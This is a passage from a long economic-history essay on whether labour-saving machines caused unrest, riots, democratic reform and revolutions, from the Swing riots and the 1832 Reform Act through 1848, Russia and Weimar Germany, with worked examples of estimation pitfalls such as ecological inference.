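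The soil did predict machines well enough for the method to work. A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with no heavy soil, once they had allowed for the other differences, and it had 0.218 fewer riots. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a machine:

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

This is eighteen times the simple estimate and too large to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.308 riots. The first and third rows of the table show how many riots the machines account for under each estimate, calculated by multiplying machines by riots per machine.

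| Estimate | Riots per machine | Machines per parish | Riots per parish due to machines | Share of all riots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, recorded machines only | 0.353 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 7% |
| Simple, with missing machines | 0.353 | 0.551 | 0.195 | 63% |
| Soil, recorded machines only | 6.361 | 0.062 | 0.394 | 128% |
| Soil, with missing machines | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.394 | 128% |

On the simple estimate, machines account for one riot in fourteen. On the soil estimate they account for more riots than took place.

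Unrecorded machines explain much of the difference. Caprettini and Voth know of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, so all of them had machines, but only 36 (11 per cent) had an advertisement that mentioned one. If advertisements and surveys missed machines everywhere at that rate, the average parish had about 0.55 machines, and the simple estimate rises to 63 per cent of all riots. This assumes that an unrecorded machine provoked as many riots as the estimate assigns to a recorded one, which is a guess. If parishes with one advertised machine usually had several more, the estimate attributes to one machine the riots that all of them provoked, and 63 per cent is too high. If most parishes with machines had only one, many parishes recorded as having none did have one. That narrows the measured gap in riots between parishes with and without recorded machines, and makes 63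 per cent too low.

On the soil estimate, the same correction lowers the effect of each machine from 6.4 riots to a believable figure of about 0.7. The share of riots attributed to machines stays at 128 per cent, because there are nine times as many machines and each caused a ninth as many riots. That share would fall only if the newspapers had missed a larger proportion of machines on light soil than on clay. Chance may also explain the excess over 100 per cent, since the 95 per cent range runs from about 64 to 192 per cent. Or soil may have affected riots in some way unrelated to threshing machines.

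Caprettini and Voth checked for this last possibility. Parishes with heavy and light soil were similar in poor relief spending, occupations, population density and the share of land under cereals. They also searched newspapers from 1750 to 1829 and found 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines. Parishes on light soil had no more of these than parishes on clay, which counts against the idea that wheat country had always been riotous. But the average parish had 0.067 incidents over that whole period and 0.308 in the three years of Swing, so a moderate difference before 1830 would have been hard to detect. The check also cannot rule out a problem specific to 1830, such as a wet summer that damaged wheat more than other crops, although the results of the simple regressions changed little as other controls were added.

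Any single estimate of how much unrest threshing machines caused is doubtful for two reasons. Comparing parishes could overstate the effect, because rioters could only break a machine where there was one. Parishes with machines would have had more incidents even if the rioters were angry only about wages and attacked the machine because it was the nearest thing the farmer owned. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Most of the 3,000 incidents were something else, but the attacks were enough to raise the count in parishes that had machines. The comparison could also understate the effect, because riots spread by imitation. The Elham men acted against threshing machines, and their example set off wage protests in parishes that may have had no machines. A comparison between parishes doesn't attribute those protests to machines, although they might not have happened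 without the machines at Elham.

The evidence that threshing machines made riots more likely is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the share of riots they caused. The low estimate of 7 per cent depends on leaving out eight or nine of every ten machines. An estimate near 100 per cent would mean that harvests, revolutions abroad and poor relief hardly mattered, which historians of Swing do not believe.

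The machines' harm to labourers' incomes is harder to detect than their effect on rioting. Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6 per cent where the machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. Their summary figures put average winter unemployment in 1834 at 12.8 per cent, so the two numbers are probably the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. Either way, the difference is about two percentage points, based on a few hundred parishes with usable replies. The machines could therefore make a riot more likely without putting a large part of the village out of work.

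The Swing rioters had more success than the Luddites. Griffin notes that farmers who replaced their machines often suffered arson, and that in many districts threshing machines did not come back into general use until the early 1840s. Caprettini and Voth claimed in *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), an earlier version of their study, that for decades farmers in the areas that had rioted adopted new technology more slowly and inventors there took out fewer patents. The abstract of the published version leaves this claim out.

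### Where labourers could leave

A displaced thresher could leave or protest, the options Hirschman called exit and voice. Caprettini and Voth looked for evidence of this choice by splitting parishes into two halves by their distance from 15 manufacturing centres. In the more distant half, each recorded machine was associated with significantly more riots. In the nearer half, the effect was about a third as large. They conclude that labourers left instead of rioting where they could find other work.

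They also divided the parishes by how much land had been enclosed before 1820. The effect of machines was strong where enclosure had gone furthest and markedly weaker elsewhere. Where the common had not been enclosed, a labourer who kept a cow on it still had something to live on when the threshing work stopped.

Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because soil predicts machines too weakly within half the sample for them to use the soil method. They used simple comparisons instead, which have the problems of missing machines and hidden causes. They also did not observe anyone leaving. Farmers near Manchester may have had to pay more to keep their men, who would then have had less to riot about. The enclosure data were available to them only for districts, each of which covers many parishes. Their account of exit is plausible and agrees with Joel Mokyr's point about emigration,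 but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that machines led to riots. They nevertheless drew a policy lesson from this account on an LSE blog, favouring social safety nets and alternative employment over limits on how fast employers adopt technology.

### Why the spinners did not revolt

Unrest did not rise in step with lost work. About 700,000 people had depended on hand spinning, but the loss of that work met only some resistance at the start. Crowds in Lancashire burned the first spinning jennies in 1768 and 1769. Ten years later they destroyed Richard Arkwright's mill at Birkacre on their second attempt. Two of them had been shot dead and another had drowned during the first. Hobsbawm notes that the crowds spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and broke the larger ones, which suited only factories. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies out of general use there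 until the late 1780s. Knitting Together's *Worsted innovations* records that protests in Leicester drove the owners of a new worsted-spinning machine to move it to Market Harborough. But hand spinning disappeared from the rest of England over the next fifty years without unrest on the scale of Swing.

That the spinners were women probably mattered. Griffin finds that machine-breakers were almost always men, who formed gangs with friends from work and the alehouse, and that women joined the Swing protests mainly over poor relief. Men may also have fought hardest against machines that took men's work. Hosiers used the wide frame, and farmers the threshing machine, to replace men with women and children, whose wages were lower. Spinning machines took work from women and, in the north, created more weaving work for their husbands.

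The spinners' greater difficulty may have been that the machines replacing them were too far away to break. Threshing machines stood in barns in the threshers' own parishes, but a spinner in Suffolk lost her work to machines on rivers in Derbyshire or Lancashire. The early riots fit this explanation, because they happened where the machines were. So does an incident at Bury St Edmunds in Suffolk in 1816, when a crowd rioting over bread and wages targeted a hosier's premises that contained spinning jennies, and only the militia saved them. The fact that spinners were scattered seems a weaker explanation. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, describe them working at home all over the country, in remote uplands as well as in towns, but the stocking knitters were scattered too, and Hobsbawm argues that breaking machines suited scattered workers especially well.

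A third possibility is that the spinners lost their work too gradually. Wool and flax spinning were mechanised after cotton, so the whole trade never collapsed in one bad winter. Caprettini and Voth stress that threshing changed quickly, unlike most work affected by new technology. But if Griffin is right that labourers in many of the places that rioted had lived with threshing machines for decades, Swing was not a response to a sudden loss either. Hobsbawm's version of the argument is more convincing. He says that employers tend to bring in machines when trade is good and workers can find other jobs, and that by the time a slump comes, a new workforce runs the machines and it is too late to stop them.

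Spinning also usually supplemented a husband's or father's wage, while a labourer who lost his threshing work lost up to half of the main earner's winter income. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* argues that the loss of spinning hit families unequally, depending on who was in the household and what other work the district offered. Still, Humphries and Schneider call the loss often disastrous, and say that people at the time widely blamed it for the soaring cost of poor relief. Parish relief may have kept the spinners quiet by paying them just enough to live on.

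We cannot tell from two such different episodes which of these reasons counted most, but they make it unlikely that the number of jobs lost is a good guide to the amount of unrest. The spinners' loss may also have led to riots later, through other people. By 1830 many labourers in the south and east were supporting on one wage families that used to live on two or three, and the Swing crowds demanded higher wages and more poor relief, among other things. Caprettini and Voth did not allow for the loss of spinning. Arthur Young's list of places that had spinning around 1770 could be used to test whether it contributed to the riots. If it did, those places should have had more riots in 1830 than similar places that had no spinning, whether or not they had a threshing machine.

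## Why some industrialising countries reformed and others had communist revolutions

The Swing riots frightened British voters, although the rioters could not vote themselves. Parliament widened the franchise in 1832, a year and a half after the riots peaked, and Britain went through the rest of its industrialisation without a revolution. Russia was among the last large countries in Europe to industrialise, and it had a communist revolution in 1917. Karl Marx had broadly expected such revolutions to happen first in the most industrialised countries.

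### Marx's prediction

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx praised Ricardo's chapter on machinery, which argued that machines could make workers redundant, and went further by claiming that capitalism did this all the time. In his account, competition forces every employer to cut costs by installing machines, so a growing share of capital goes into equipment rather than wages. The displaced workers form what Marx called an industrial reserve army. They will take almost any job, which holds down the pay of those still employed. When trade booms and wages start to rise, employers install more machines and the reserve army grows again.

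Marx concluded that wealth would concentrate among a shrinking class of owners while misery grew among the workers. Factories would bring those workers together, and they would learn to organise and eventually overthrow the owners. On this reasoning, revolution should come first where industry is most advanced. Friedrich Engels made a similar prediction in 1847, in a draft programme that preceded the *Communist Manifesto*. He expected revolution in England, America, France and Germany at about the same time, moving fastest in England and slowest in Germany.

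Marx's own forecasts were less rigid. He wrote that the worker's situation must get worse whether his pay was high or low, so rising wages alone would not have proved him wrong. In 1872 he told an audience in Amsterdam that English and American workers might reach their goal peacefully. Ten years later he and Engels accepted that Russia might have its revolution first, provided it set off workers' revolutions in the West.

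Marx published *Capital* in 1867, when British income inequality was near its peak. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) cites figures showing that the Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales (0 if everyone earns the same, 1 if one person earns everything) rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Not every economic historian accepts this series, but by Allen's estimates and most others, real wages also grew strongly in the decades after 1871, even as machines kept spreading.

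### Why an elite would share power

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich gave the poor the vote to avoid revolution, even though they had good reason to expect that poor voters would tax them. Paying the poor not to revolt would have cost less, but the rich faced a commitment problem like the one between rising and declining states. The poor can threaten revolt only now and then, and once the danger has passed the rich have no reason to go on paying, so the poor can't rely on a promise of future payments.

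For example, in a hypothetical country, 80 poor people earn £10 a year each and 20 rich people earn £60 each. The government can take at most a quarter of all income, because at higher rates the rich would shift their wealth to uses it cannot tax. If it takes a quarter and shares the money equally, everyone receives £5, leaving each poor person with £12.50 and each rich person with £50. If the poor revolt instead, they seize everything, but the fighting destroys 56 per cent of the country's wealth, so each of them ends up with £11 a year.

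The poor would therefore choose revolt over the present £10, and a lasting share of taxes over revolt. Let *q* be the chance that in any given year they are organised enough to revolt. If the rich keep power and pay only when threatened, the poor will get the extra £2.50 this year and afterwards only in dangerous years. Suppose people value each year at nine tenths of the year before it. The present year then makes up a tenth of the value of the whole future, and the offer is worth, as an average yearly income,

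10 + 2.50 × (0.1 + 0.9*q*).

The payments prevent a revolt if the offer is worth at least £11 to the poor, which requires *q* to be at least one third. If the poor can revolt only once in 25 years, the offer is worth £10.34 and they will reject it. The rich then have to concede the vote, which is worth £12.50 because poor voters are the majority and will set the tax every year. If the poor can revolt every second year, the offer is worth £11.38 and the rich can stay in power by paying.

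It follows that a strong and permanent workers' movement makes democracy less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance under Bismarck in the 1880s but became a full democracy only in 1919, while Britain and France, where workers were less organised, extended the vote earlier.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to the paper. The original argument breaks down, for example, if the poor can revolt once in ten years and expect to get the vote the next time they threaten to. One year's payment will then satisfy them for now. But if that works, the rich will pay every time and never concede the vote, so the poor will stop expecting it and the payment will no longer satisfy them. Neither always conceding nor always paying is stable. In the only consistent outcome, the rich sometimes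 concede the vote and sometimes risk offering only a payment, and the poor sometimes revolt when offered only a payment. Revolutions can therefore happen in the model even though the vote would have prevented them.

### Riots and reform in Britain, 1830 to 1832

In November 1830, at the height of the Swing riots, the new prime minister, Earl Grey, announced parliamentary reform and told the House of Lords that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Politicians say such things to win over opponents, so his words are weak evidence of why anyone supported him.

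Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, looked for better evidence in election results. In 1830 at most 3 per cent of the English could vote, and many members of parliament owed their seats to a local landowner. Most of the 244 constituencies were small market towns surrounded by farmland. The riots fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The second election was close to a referendum on reform, which Grey's Whig party and a few Radicals supported and most of the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each constituency and tested whether constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards the Whigs.

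The Whigs' share of English seats rose from 42.9 per cent to 56.6 per cent, a gain of 13.7 points. Each extra riot near a constituency was associated with a Whig gain of 0.47 points, after controlling for how the constituency had voted before, its economy and the power of local patrons. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which corresponds to 4.5 points, or a third of the total gain. Aidt and Franck put the riots' share of the gain at about half. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that had none or one, the riots accounted for about 11 points.

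Aidt and Franck also used an instrumental variable, the time it took to walk to each constituency from Sevenoaks in Kent. They date the first Swing incidents there to three weeks before the machine-breaking at Elham. The riots spread along the roads, which had not been laid out to benefit the Whigs. This method gives a Whig gain of 2.53 points per riot, or 24 points for the average constituency. That implies the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots, which is hard to believe of a party that had just taken office after decades of Tory rule. Distance from Kent is also correlated with many other things. When they controlled for latitude and longitude, walking time predicted the riots too weakly for the method to be reliable.

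The timing checks are more persuasive than any of the estimates. Constituencies near the riots were not unusually Whig in 1826, 1830 or 1835, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no detectable difference. Voters were therefore responding to something local that happened between the 1830 and 1831 elections.

Members of parliament reacted differently. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) studied the vote of 22 March 1831, when the House of Commons passed the reform bill at its second reading by 302 votes to 301. It compared 466 English members by how much protest of various kinds their counties had seen since 1828. Violence in the countryside, mostly the Swing riots, had no effect on how members voted, but 10,000 more people taking part in urban violence raised the chance that a member supported the bill by 24 percentage points. When the analysis also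 included petitions and peaceful meetings for reform, these still mattered, but the effect of urban violence was no longer distinguishable from chance.

The two results are compatible, because voters in market towns had seen ricks burning while many members spent the winter in London. With a majority of one, even a weak influence could have decided the vote. Aidt and Franck calculate that moving every member from a county with little urban violence (the 25th percentile) to one with a lot (the 75th) would have added eight to eleven votes for the bill. Self-interest mattered too, as the bill gave the counties many more seats and county members were 27 percentage points more likely to support it.

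Both studies compare places, so neither can measure the effect of a fear that was the same everywhere. All members of Parliament read the London papers and knew that a revolution had just overthrown the French king, and if this made them all slightly more willing to vote for reform, the comparison would miss it. On the other hand, Whig leaders had favoured reform long before the barn burnings. Aidt and Franck conclude that the old Parliament would have been reformed eventually, but not in 1832.

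The Reform Act fits the theory badly. It raised the electorate only from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent, and it gave farm labourers no vote. Acemoglu and Robinson say in a footnote that giving the vote to a few of the poor has no commitment value in their model, since the rich still set the taxes. Consistent with this, the new Parliament replaced the old Poor Law in 1834 with a harsher system meant to force the able-bodied poor into workhouses. Aidt and Franck suggest that the Act won over the middle-class reformers who might otherwise have led the labourers. That is plausible, but it is a different theory, in which the elite splits its opponents instead of making a lasting promise to the poor.

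The later reforms fit better. The Act of 1867 followed a business downturn and riots in Hyde Park in July 1866, and it made workers the majority of voters in every urban constituency. A third Act in 1884 doubled the electorate again. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, although the First World War accounts for much of that increase.

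Other historians attribute the 1867 Reform Act to party rivalry. Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative leader in the Commons, helped defeat a moderate Liberal bill and then passed a more radical one, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where they were strong. The party lost the next election. This suggests that Disraeli was trying to limit the damage from a reform he thought he could not stop, although he may simply have miscalculated.

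### 1848

Marx thought he had seen the beginning of a workers' revolution in Silesia, a textile region of Prussia. Handloom weavers' pay had collapsed there because they were competing with machine-made cloth. In June 1844 they marched on the merchants who bought their work and wrecked the house and stores of one firm. Prussian soldiers shot eleven people dead and ended the revolt within days. Marx wrote that the weavers were ahead of English and French workers because they had destroyed the merchants' account books as well as machines.

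Like the Suffolk spinners, the weavers suffered mainly from machines that were too far away to attack, but the merchants who set their pay were nearby, and the weavers could attack them instead. Their revolt did not spread. Four years later revolution broke out in Paris and, within weeks, in Berlin, Vienna, Milan and dozens of smaller capitals. By then there were many other problems besides the price of cloth.

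Potato blight reached the Continent in 1845, and the grain harvest of 1846 was poor. Families that had to spend more on bread bought fewer clothes and shoes, so the food crisis became an industrial slump. Helge Berger and Mark Spoerer (2001) compared 27 European countries in *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848*. They found that a sharp rise in food prices, with the downturn that followed, predicted well where revolutions broke out. They concluded that the main trigger was immediate economic misery and the fear of it, whereas many historians had explained the revolutions by the spread of liberal and nationalist ideas and by long-term social change.

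Timing also counts against ideas as the trigger, because liberal ideas had been circulating for decades before so many governments fell in the same spring. Ideas can explain what the revolutionaries wanted. Hungry crowds asked for constitutions in 1789 and 1848, whereas those in earlier centuries had mostly asked for cheaper bread. The test is fairly weak, because the 27 countries were not independent cases. News of the Paris rising reached all of them, and a government might have fallen in March because another had fallen in February.

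If Berger and Spoerer are right, 1848 is poor evidence that machines cause revolutions, because potato blight and bad weather caused the food price shock. Another reason for doubt is that the workers who brought down the French monarchy were mainly artisans, not factory hands. Food was also expensive in Britain and Belgium, the most industrial countries in Europe, but neither had a revolution. Belgium's parliament responded to the news from Paris by lowering the property qualification for voting to the constitutional minimum. The British government rejected the demands of the Chartists, a mass movement for working men's right to vote, and met their large demonstration in April 1848 with soldiers and tens of thousands of special constables.

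Events in France fit poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that an elite cannot take the vote back. The 1848 revolution brought in universal male suffrage, but in 1850 the assembly removed 2.8 million men from the rolls, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon ended the republic with a coup. Prussia kept its new parliament but weighted votes by how much tax a man paid. A vote is a better guarantee than a promise of money, but only if the army is willing to respect it.

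### Russia and China

Russia's industrial boom began in the 1890s, when the state built railways and drew in foreign capital. Factories and mines employed only about three million workers, in an empire of some 170 million people, roughly four fifths of them peasants. But the new factories copied the largest in the West. In 1914 about 41 per cent of Russian factory workers were in firms with more than a thousand employees, against 18 per cent in the United States. These percentages come from Leon Trotsky, who organised the communist seizure of power and used them to explain how such a small working class could take a capital city.

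Russian peasants wanted land. When the tsar freed the serfs in 1861, many received less land than they had farmed before, and they had to pay for it in instalments until 1907. The rural population roughly doubled over the same period. A growing population with too little land would have caused unrest even in a country with no factories.

There is little sign of Marx's reserve army of unemployed workers in Russia's path to revolution. Russian factories were hiring, and the great strike wave of 1912 to 1914 came during a boom. Industry contributed to the revolution by concentrating angry workers in the two largest cities, where they lived in crowded barracks and tenements and the police harassed or closed their unions.

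A broken promise also contributed to the revolution in Russia. In 1905, after Japan had defeated Russia and strikes had paralysed the country, Nicholas II promised an elected parliament, the Duma. By 1907 the danger had passed, and his government dissolved the Duma and rewrote the electoral law in favour of landowners. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the tsar had shown the poor that they could not rely on his concessions.

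Historians disagree about whether Russia would have had a revolution without the First World War. Leopold Haimson argued in the 1960s that a crisis was already coming, and pointed to the barricades that strikers built in St Petersburg in July 1914. But those strikes did not spread to most other cities, and the soldiers obeyed orders. By 1917 the state had conscripted about 15 million men, paid for the war by printing money, and lost control of the railways that fed the capital. On 8 March women textile workers in Petrograd (the wartime name of St Petersburg) went on strike for bread. Within days the garrison joined the crowds, and the tsar abdicated on 15 March.

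The liberals and moderate socialists who took over promised everyone the vote, but this concession did not end the danger of revolution as expected. The new government kept fighting Germany and put off land reform until an elected assembly could meet. Peasants seized estates without waiting, and soldiers went home to get their share. Lenin's Bolsheviks offered peace at once and approved the seizures, and in November they took power. In the assembly election a few weeks later, they won only about a quarter of the votes, well behind the peasants' party, the Socialist Revolutionaries. The Bolsheviks closed the assembly after one day.

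The theory can account for this, though Acemoglu and Robinson did not apply it to Russia. They show that even democracy will not prevent a revolution if it offers the poor less than they could take by force. In the invented country, revolt gave each poor person £11 because the fighting destroyed more than half the wealth. If it had destroyed less and left each of them with £13, a vote worth £12.50 would not have stopped the revolt. Farmland is harder to destroy than a factory, and the families who seize it already know how to farm it. On this argument, revolution is more likely where wealth is mostly land than where it is mostly machinery and skill, which is the opposite of what Marx expected.

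China is a stronger example of the same pattern. In 1949 fewer than 1% of Chinese people worked in modern industry. The Communist Party had begun in the cities, in line with Marx's view that urban workers would lead the revolution, but it lost its base there in 1927 when the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek had its members and allies in Shanghai killed. It survived by organising peasants. Japan's invasion in 1937 then drove the Nationalist government out of the richest provinces, and communist membership grew from about 40,000 that year to 1.2 million in 1945. As in Russia, peasants joined the revolutionaries because they wanted land, and war broke the state that had repressed them. Forced industrialisation followed both revolutions and was accompanied by famine.

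South Korea and Taiwan also had peasants who wanted land, and communist armies were close by. Their governments redistributed land before anyone could seize it. Acemoglu and Robinson report that South Korea's reform covered half of all farmland and Taiwan's about a quarter. Neither country became a democracy until decades later. Redistributing land seems to give people lasting security that a temporary payment cannot, because a family can build on a farm it owns and a government would need force to take it back.

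### Why Britain and Germany did not follow

Historians usually credit emigration, unions, social insurance and the vote with keeping industrial Europe from revolution. All of these existed by 1914, but they came at different times, and only one or two were available in Britain's most dangerous years. In 1842, when a general strike stopped much of the industrial north, hardly any workers could vote, unions were weak and there was no social insurance.

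The Poor Law gave some protection to English workers who lost their jobs to machines. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, point out that parishes had been relieving the poor since Elizabethan times because harvests failed, and that the system ended up supporting these workers too. Relief became less generous after 1834 but continued. The end of the grain tariffs in 1846 and the recovery in wages also helped.

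Some 50 million people left Europe in the century before the First World War, which gives weight to Mokyr's point about emigration. The idea that emigration works as a safety valve assumes that those who leave are the ones who would have protested, and that those who stay become quieter. The best evidence is against the second assumption. Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, studied Sweden, which lost about a quarter of its population to America. They used severe frosts in the 1860s as an instrumental variable, because frost drove people out of some districts and, where a port was near, others followed them for decades. Districts that lost more people went on to have more union members, more strikers and more votes for the left, and their local governments spent more on welfare.

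The likely reason is that workers who can leave, or whose neighbours have left, are harder to replace and can ask for more. If so, emigration helped to prevent revolution by making reform easier to win, not simply by removing discontented people. This evidence comes from one country, where the state rarely shot strikers, so it may not apply elsewhere. It does mean that exit and voice are not always alternatives, although the English evidence about labourers near manufacturing towns seemed to suggest they were.

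Germany is the best test of whether social insurance reduced support for socialism. Between 1883 and 1889 Bismarck introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance for workers, while a separate law banned socialist meetings and newspapers. If the aim was to win workers away from socialism, the insurance failed. The Social Democrats' share of the vote rose from about 6 per cent in 1881 to 20 per cent in 1890 and 35 per cent in 1912, when they became the largest party in parliament. The sums spent on insurance were also small. In the figures Acemoglu and Robinson use, redistribution in Germany rose substantially only in the 1920s.

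Yet as the party grew, it became less interested in revolution. It had seats, newspapers, and union allies with some 2.5 million members by 1913, and a civil war would have put all of these at risk. In 1914 it voted to fund the war. When the army collapsed in the autumn of 1918, sailors mutinied, councils of workers and soldiers took over the cities, and the emperor fled. Germany had a revolution with the same trigger as Russia's, but the Social Democrats took charge of it and called elections. Within a week of the armistice, employers recognised the unions and agreed to an eight-hour day. When communists tried to seize Berlin in January 1919, the government sent troops, who defeated them.

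Sweden reached democracy in the same months, though it had not fought in the war. Its Conservators had blocked equal suffrage until November 1918, when hunger, protests and the news from Russia and Germany changed their minds. The same shock produced democracy in two countries with strong unions and moderate socialist parties, and communism in Russia, which had neither. Three cases cannot prove that the unions made the difference. Russia was also poorer, had more peasants short of land, and stayed in the war after its army no longer wanted to fight. But frightened elites clearly benefited from having organisations that could accept an offer on workers' behalf and keep their side of it.

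Britain is harder to judge because it won the First World War. Only about six in ten British men could vote before 1918. Gradual reform may have made the country safe from revolution, but no one knows what would have happened in Glasgow or London if the British army had collapsed too.

### Strikers who were gaining

Marx expected the angriest workers to be the ones machines had impoverished. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) examines who protested when a later technology, electric power, spread in Sweden. It covers strikes in 2,470 parishes in the early twentieth century, when the country was among the most strike-prone in the world.

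Factories that expected growth or trouble might have sought out electricity, so the researchers studied parishes that got it early because of their location. The state built its first two big hydroelectric plants at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, where the waterfalls and the plan for a national network required, and joined them by a power line. The 192 parishes along the route got cheap power early. Before the line was built, they had been much like other parishes, with no significant difference in strikes.

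After electricity came, strikes rose by about 11 per cent, and the number of workers on strike by about 42 per cent. Most of the increase was in what the study calls offensive strikes, for higher pay. Defensive strikes, against wage cuts or layoffs, rose by only 3 per cent. Only two strikes in the whole collection might have been attempts to block a machine. The labour force in the connected parishes grew by about 11 per cent, and semi-skilled jobs grew fastest. Electricity had made these workers scarce, and they used that scarcity to press for higher pay. Employers who had bought expensive machines also had more to lose when production stopped.

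The gap between offensive strikes, which sought gains, and defensive strikes, which resisted losses, is smaller than the headline figures suggest if one counts only whether a parish had any strike. By that measure, the chance of an offensive strike rose by 5.9 percentage points and that of a defensive one by 3.6. When Molinder and colleagues split the results by sector, they could not rule out that the difference between the two kinds was due to chance. Strikes clearly rose in industry and services, where jobs were growing, and mainly in parishes that were already industrial.

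Strikes did not rise significantly among farm workers, whose jobs were the ones at risk. Electric motors let large farms thresh, clean and crush grain with far fewer workers, the same threat that had set off the Swing riots. But a strike works by withdrawing labour, so it gives workers no leverage once their employer can do without them. The Swing labourers had burned ricks instead. Swedish farm workers in 1910 could move to factory jobs or emigrate to America, and neither would appear in strike records.

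## Unemployment, fear of socialism and the rise of fascism

Swedish farm workers around 1910 could move to factory jobs or emigrate to America. A German who lost a job in 1931 had little chance of doing either, because German factories were laying people off and the United States had sharply restricted immigration in the 1920s. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and people have since cited Nazi Germany as the standard example of mass unemployment leading to political disaster.

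Fascism was a nationalist mass movement that rejected parliamentary government, attacked socialists in the streets and promised national revival under a single leader. It first came to power in Italy under Benito Mussolini, and then in Germany under Adolf Hitler's Nazi Party. Machines could have caused fascism by destroying jobs only if they caused the unemployment and the unemployment led people to support the fascists.

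### Machines or a slump

German industry re-equipped itself quickly in the 1920s. In *The Nature of Rationalization* (1931), Otto Bauer, a leading Austrian social democrat, traces this to the end of the hyperinflation in 1923. He explains that once the currency was stable, German firms could no longer sell enough, and their managers decided that the factories were out of date. Over the next five years they copied methods that American firms had developed since 1914, including new machinery, a finer division of labour and standardised production. Germans called this rationalisation.

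Bauer was a Marxist, but in his account rationalisation at first created work rather than the reserve army of the unemployed that Marx had expected from machines. Firms rebuilding their plants ordered iron, tools and building materials. The makers of these goods hired more people at higher wages, and those people bought more clothes and furniture. From 1926 to 1928 living standards rose and, he thought, democracy grew stronger. Once most firms had re-equipped, orders for machinery fell and the machine-makers dismissed workers. These workers spent less, so shops and consumer industries suffered too, and firms could not keep their modern plants busy.

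In Bauer's account, the first people to lose their jobs had been building the new machines. Their employers dismissed them because orders stopped, not because machines had taken over their work, so this was not technological unemployment as Keynes defined it.

Total output fell, as it does in a slump, which supports him on this point. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, put the fall in Germany's national product between 1929 and 1932 at more than a quarter. Unemployment rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932, according to Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*. In a workforce of about 32 million, that means roughly one job in seven disappeared. Output per worker therefore fell by about an eighth, whereas labour-saving machines raise it. Many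 employers cut hours instead of jobs, which explains some of the fall, and the official figures miss people who stopped registering when the government reduced relief. But output per worker would still have fallen unless more than three million jobless people were missing from the figures.

In 1928, at the peak of the boom, 1.4 million people were out of work, so rationalisation had left at most roughly that many unemployed by then. The new machines may also have caused some of the later dismissals, but no one can separate those from the rest.

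Rationalisation may still have helped start the slump. German investment began to fall in 1928, a year before the Wall Street crash, as Bauer's account would lead one to expect, although other historians blame high labour costs or high interest rates. The later and larger blows had little to do with machinery. Foreign lenders stopped lending, other countries raised tariffs, and the banks failed in the summer of 1931. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues calculate in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* that more than 80 per cent of the fall in production of durable goods came after the banking crisis began.

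### Inferring votes from district totals

The Nazi vote rose as output fell. The party's share of eligible voters is a better measure of its support than its share of votes cast, because turnout changed from one election to the next.

| Election | Nazi share of eligible voters (%) | Nazi share of votes cast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| December 1924 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| May 1928 | about 2 | 2.6 |
| September 1930 | 15 | 18.3 |
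| July 1932 | 31.1 | 37.3 |
| November 1932 | 26.5 | 33.1 |
| March 1933 | 38.7 | 43.9 |

The party never won a majority, even in March 1933, when Hitler was already chancellor and his followers were intimidating opponents.

Germany had a secret ballot and no opinion polls, so no one recorded how an unemployed miner or a shopkeeper voted. Historians have only the votes cast in each district and the census counts of the people who lived there. Estimating how groups voted from such totals is called ecological inference, and the estimates can be badly wrong.

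Suppose that in one invented district 10 per cent of voters are unemployed and 30 per cent vote Nazi. In another, 30 per cent are unemployed and 40 per cent vote Nazi. More unemployment goes with more Nazi votes, so it is tempting to conclude that the unemployed voted Nazi. But at least two quite different stories fit these totals exactly:

| | District with 10% unemployed | District with 30% unemployed |
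|---|---|---|
| Nazi vote in total | 30% | 40% |
| Story A: unemployed voting Nazi | 75% | 75% |
| Story A: everyone else voting Nazi | 25% | 25% |
| Story B: unemployed voting Nazi | 0% | 0% |
| Story B: everyone else voting Nazi | 33% | 57% |

In story B no unemployed person votes Nazi. The shopkeepers do, and more of them do where their customers have no money. Something similar happened in a real election in 1968, when George Wallace ran for US president as a segregationist. White voters in North Carolina supported him more strongly in the counties where more Black people lived. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) explains that a naive reading of the county results would therefore suggest that Black voters preferred him.

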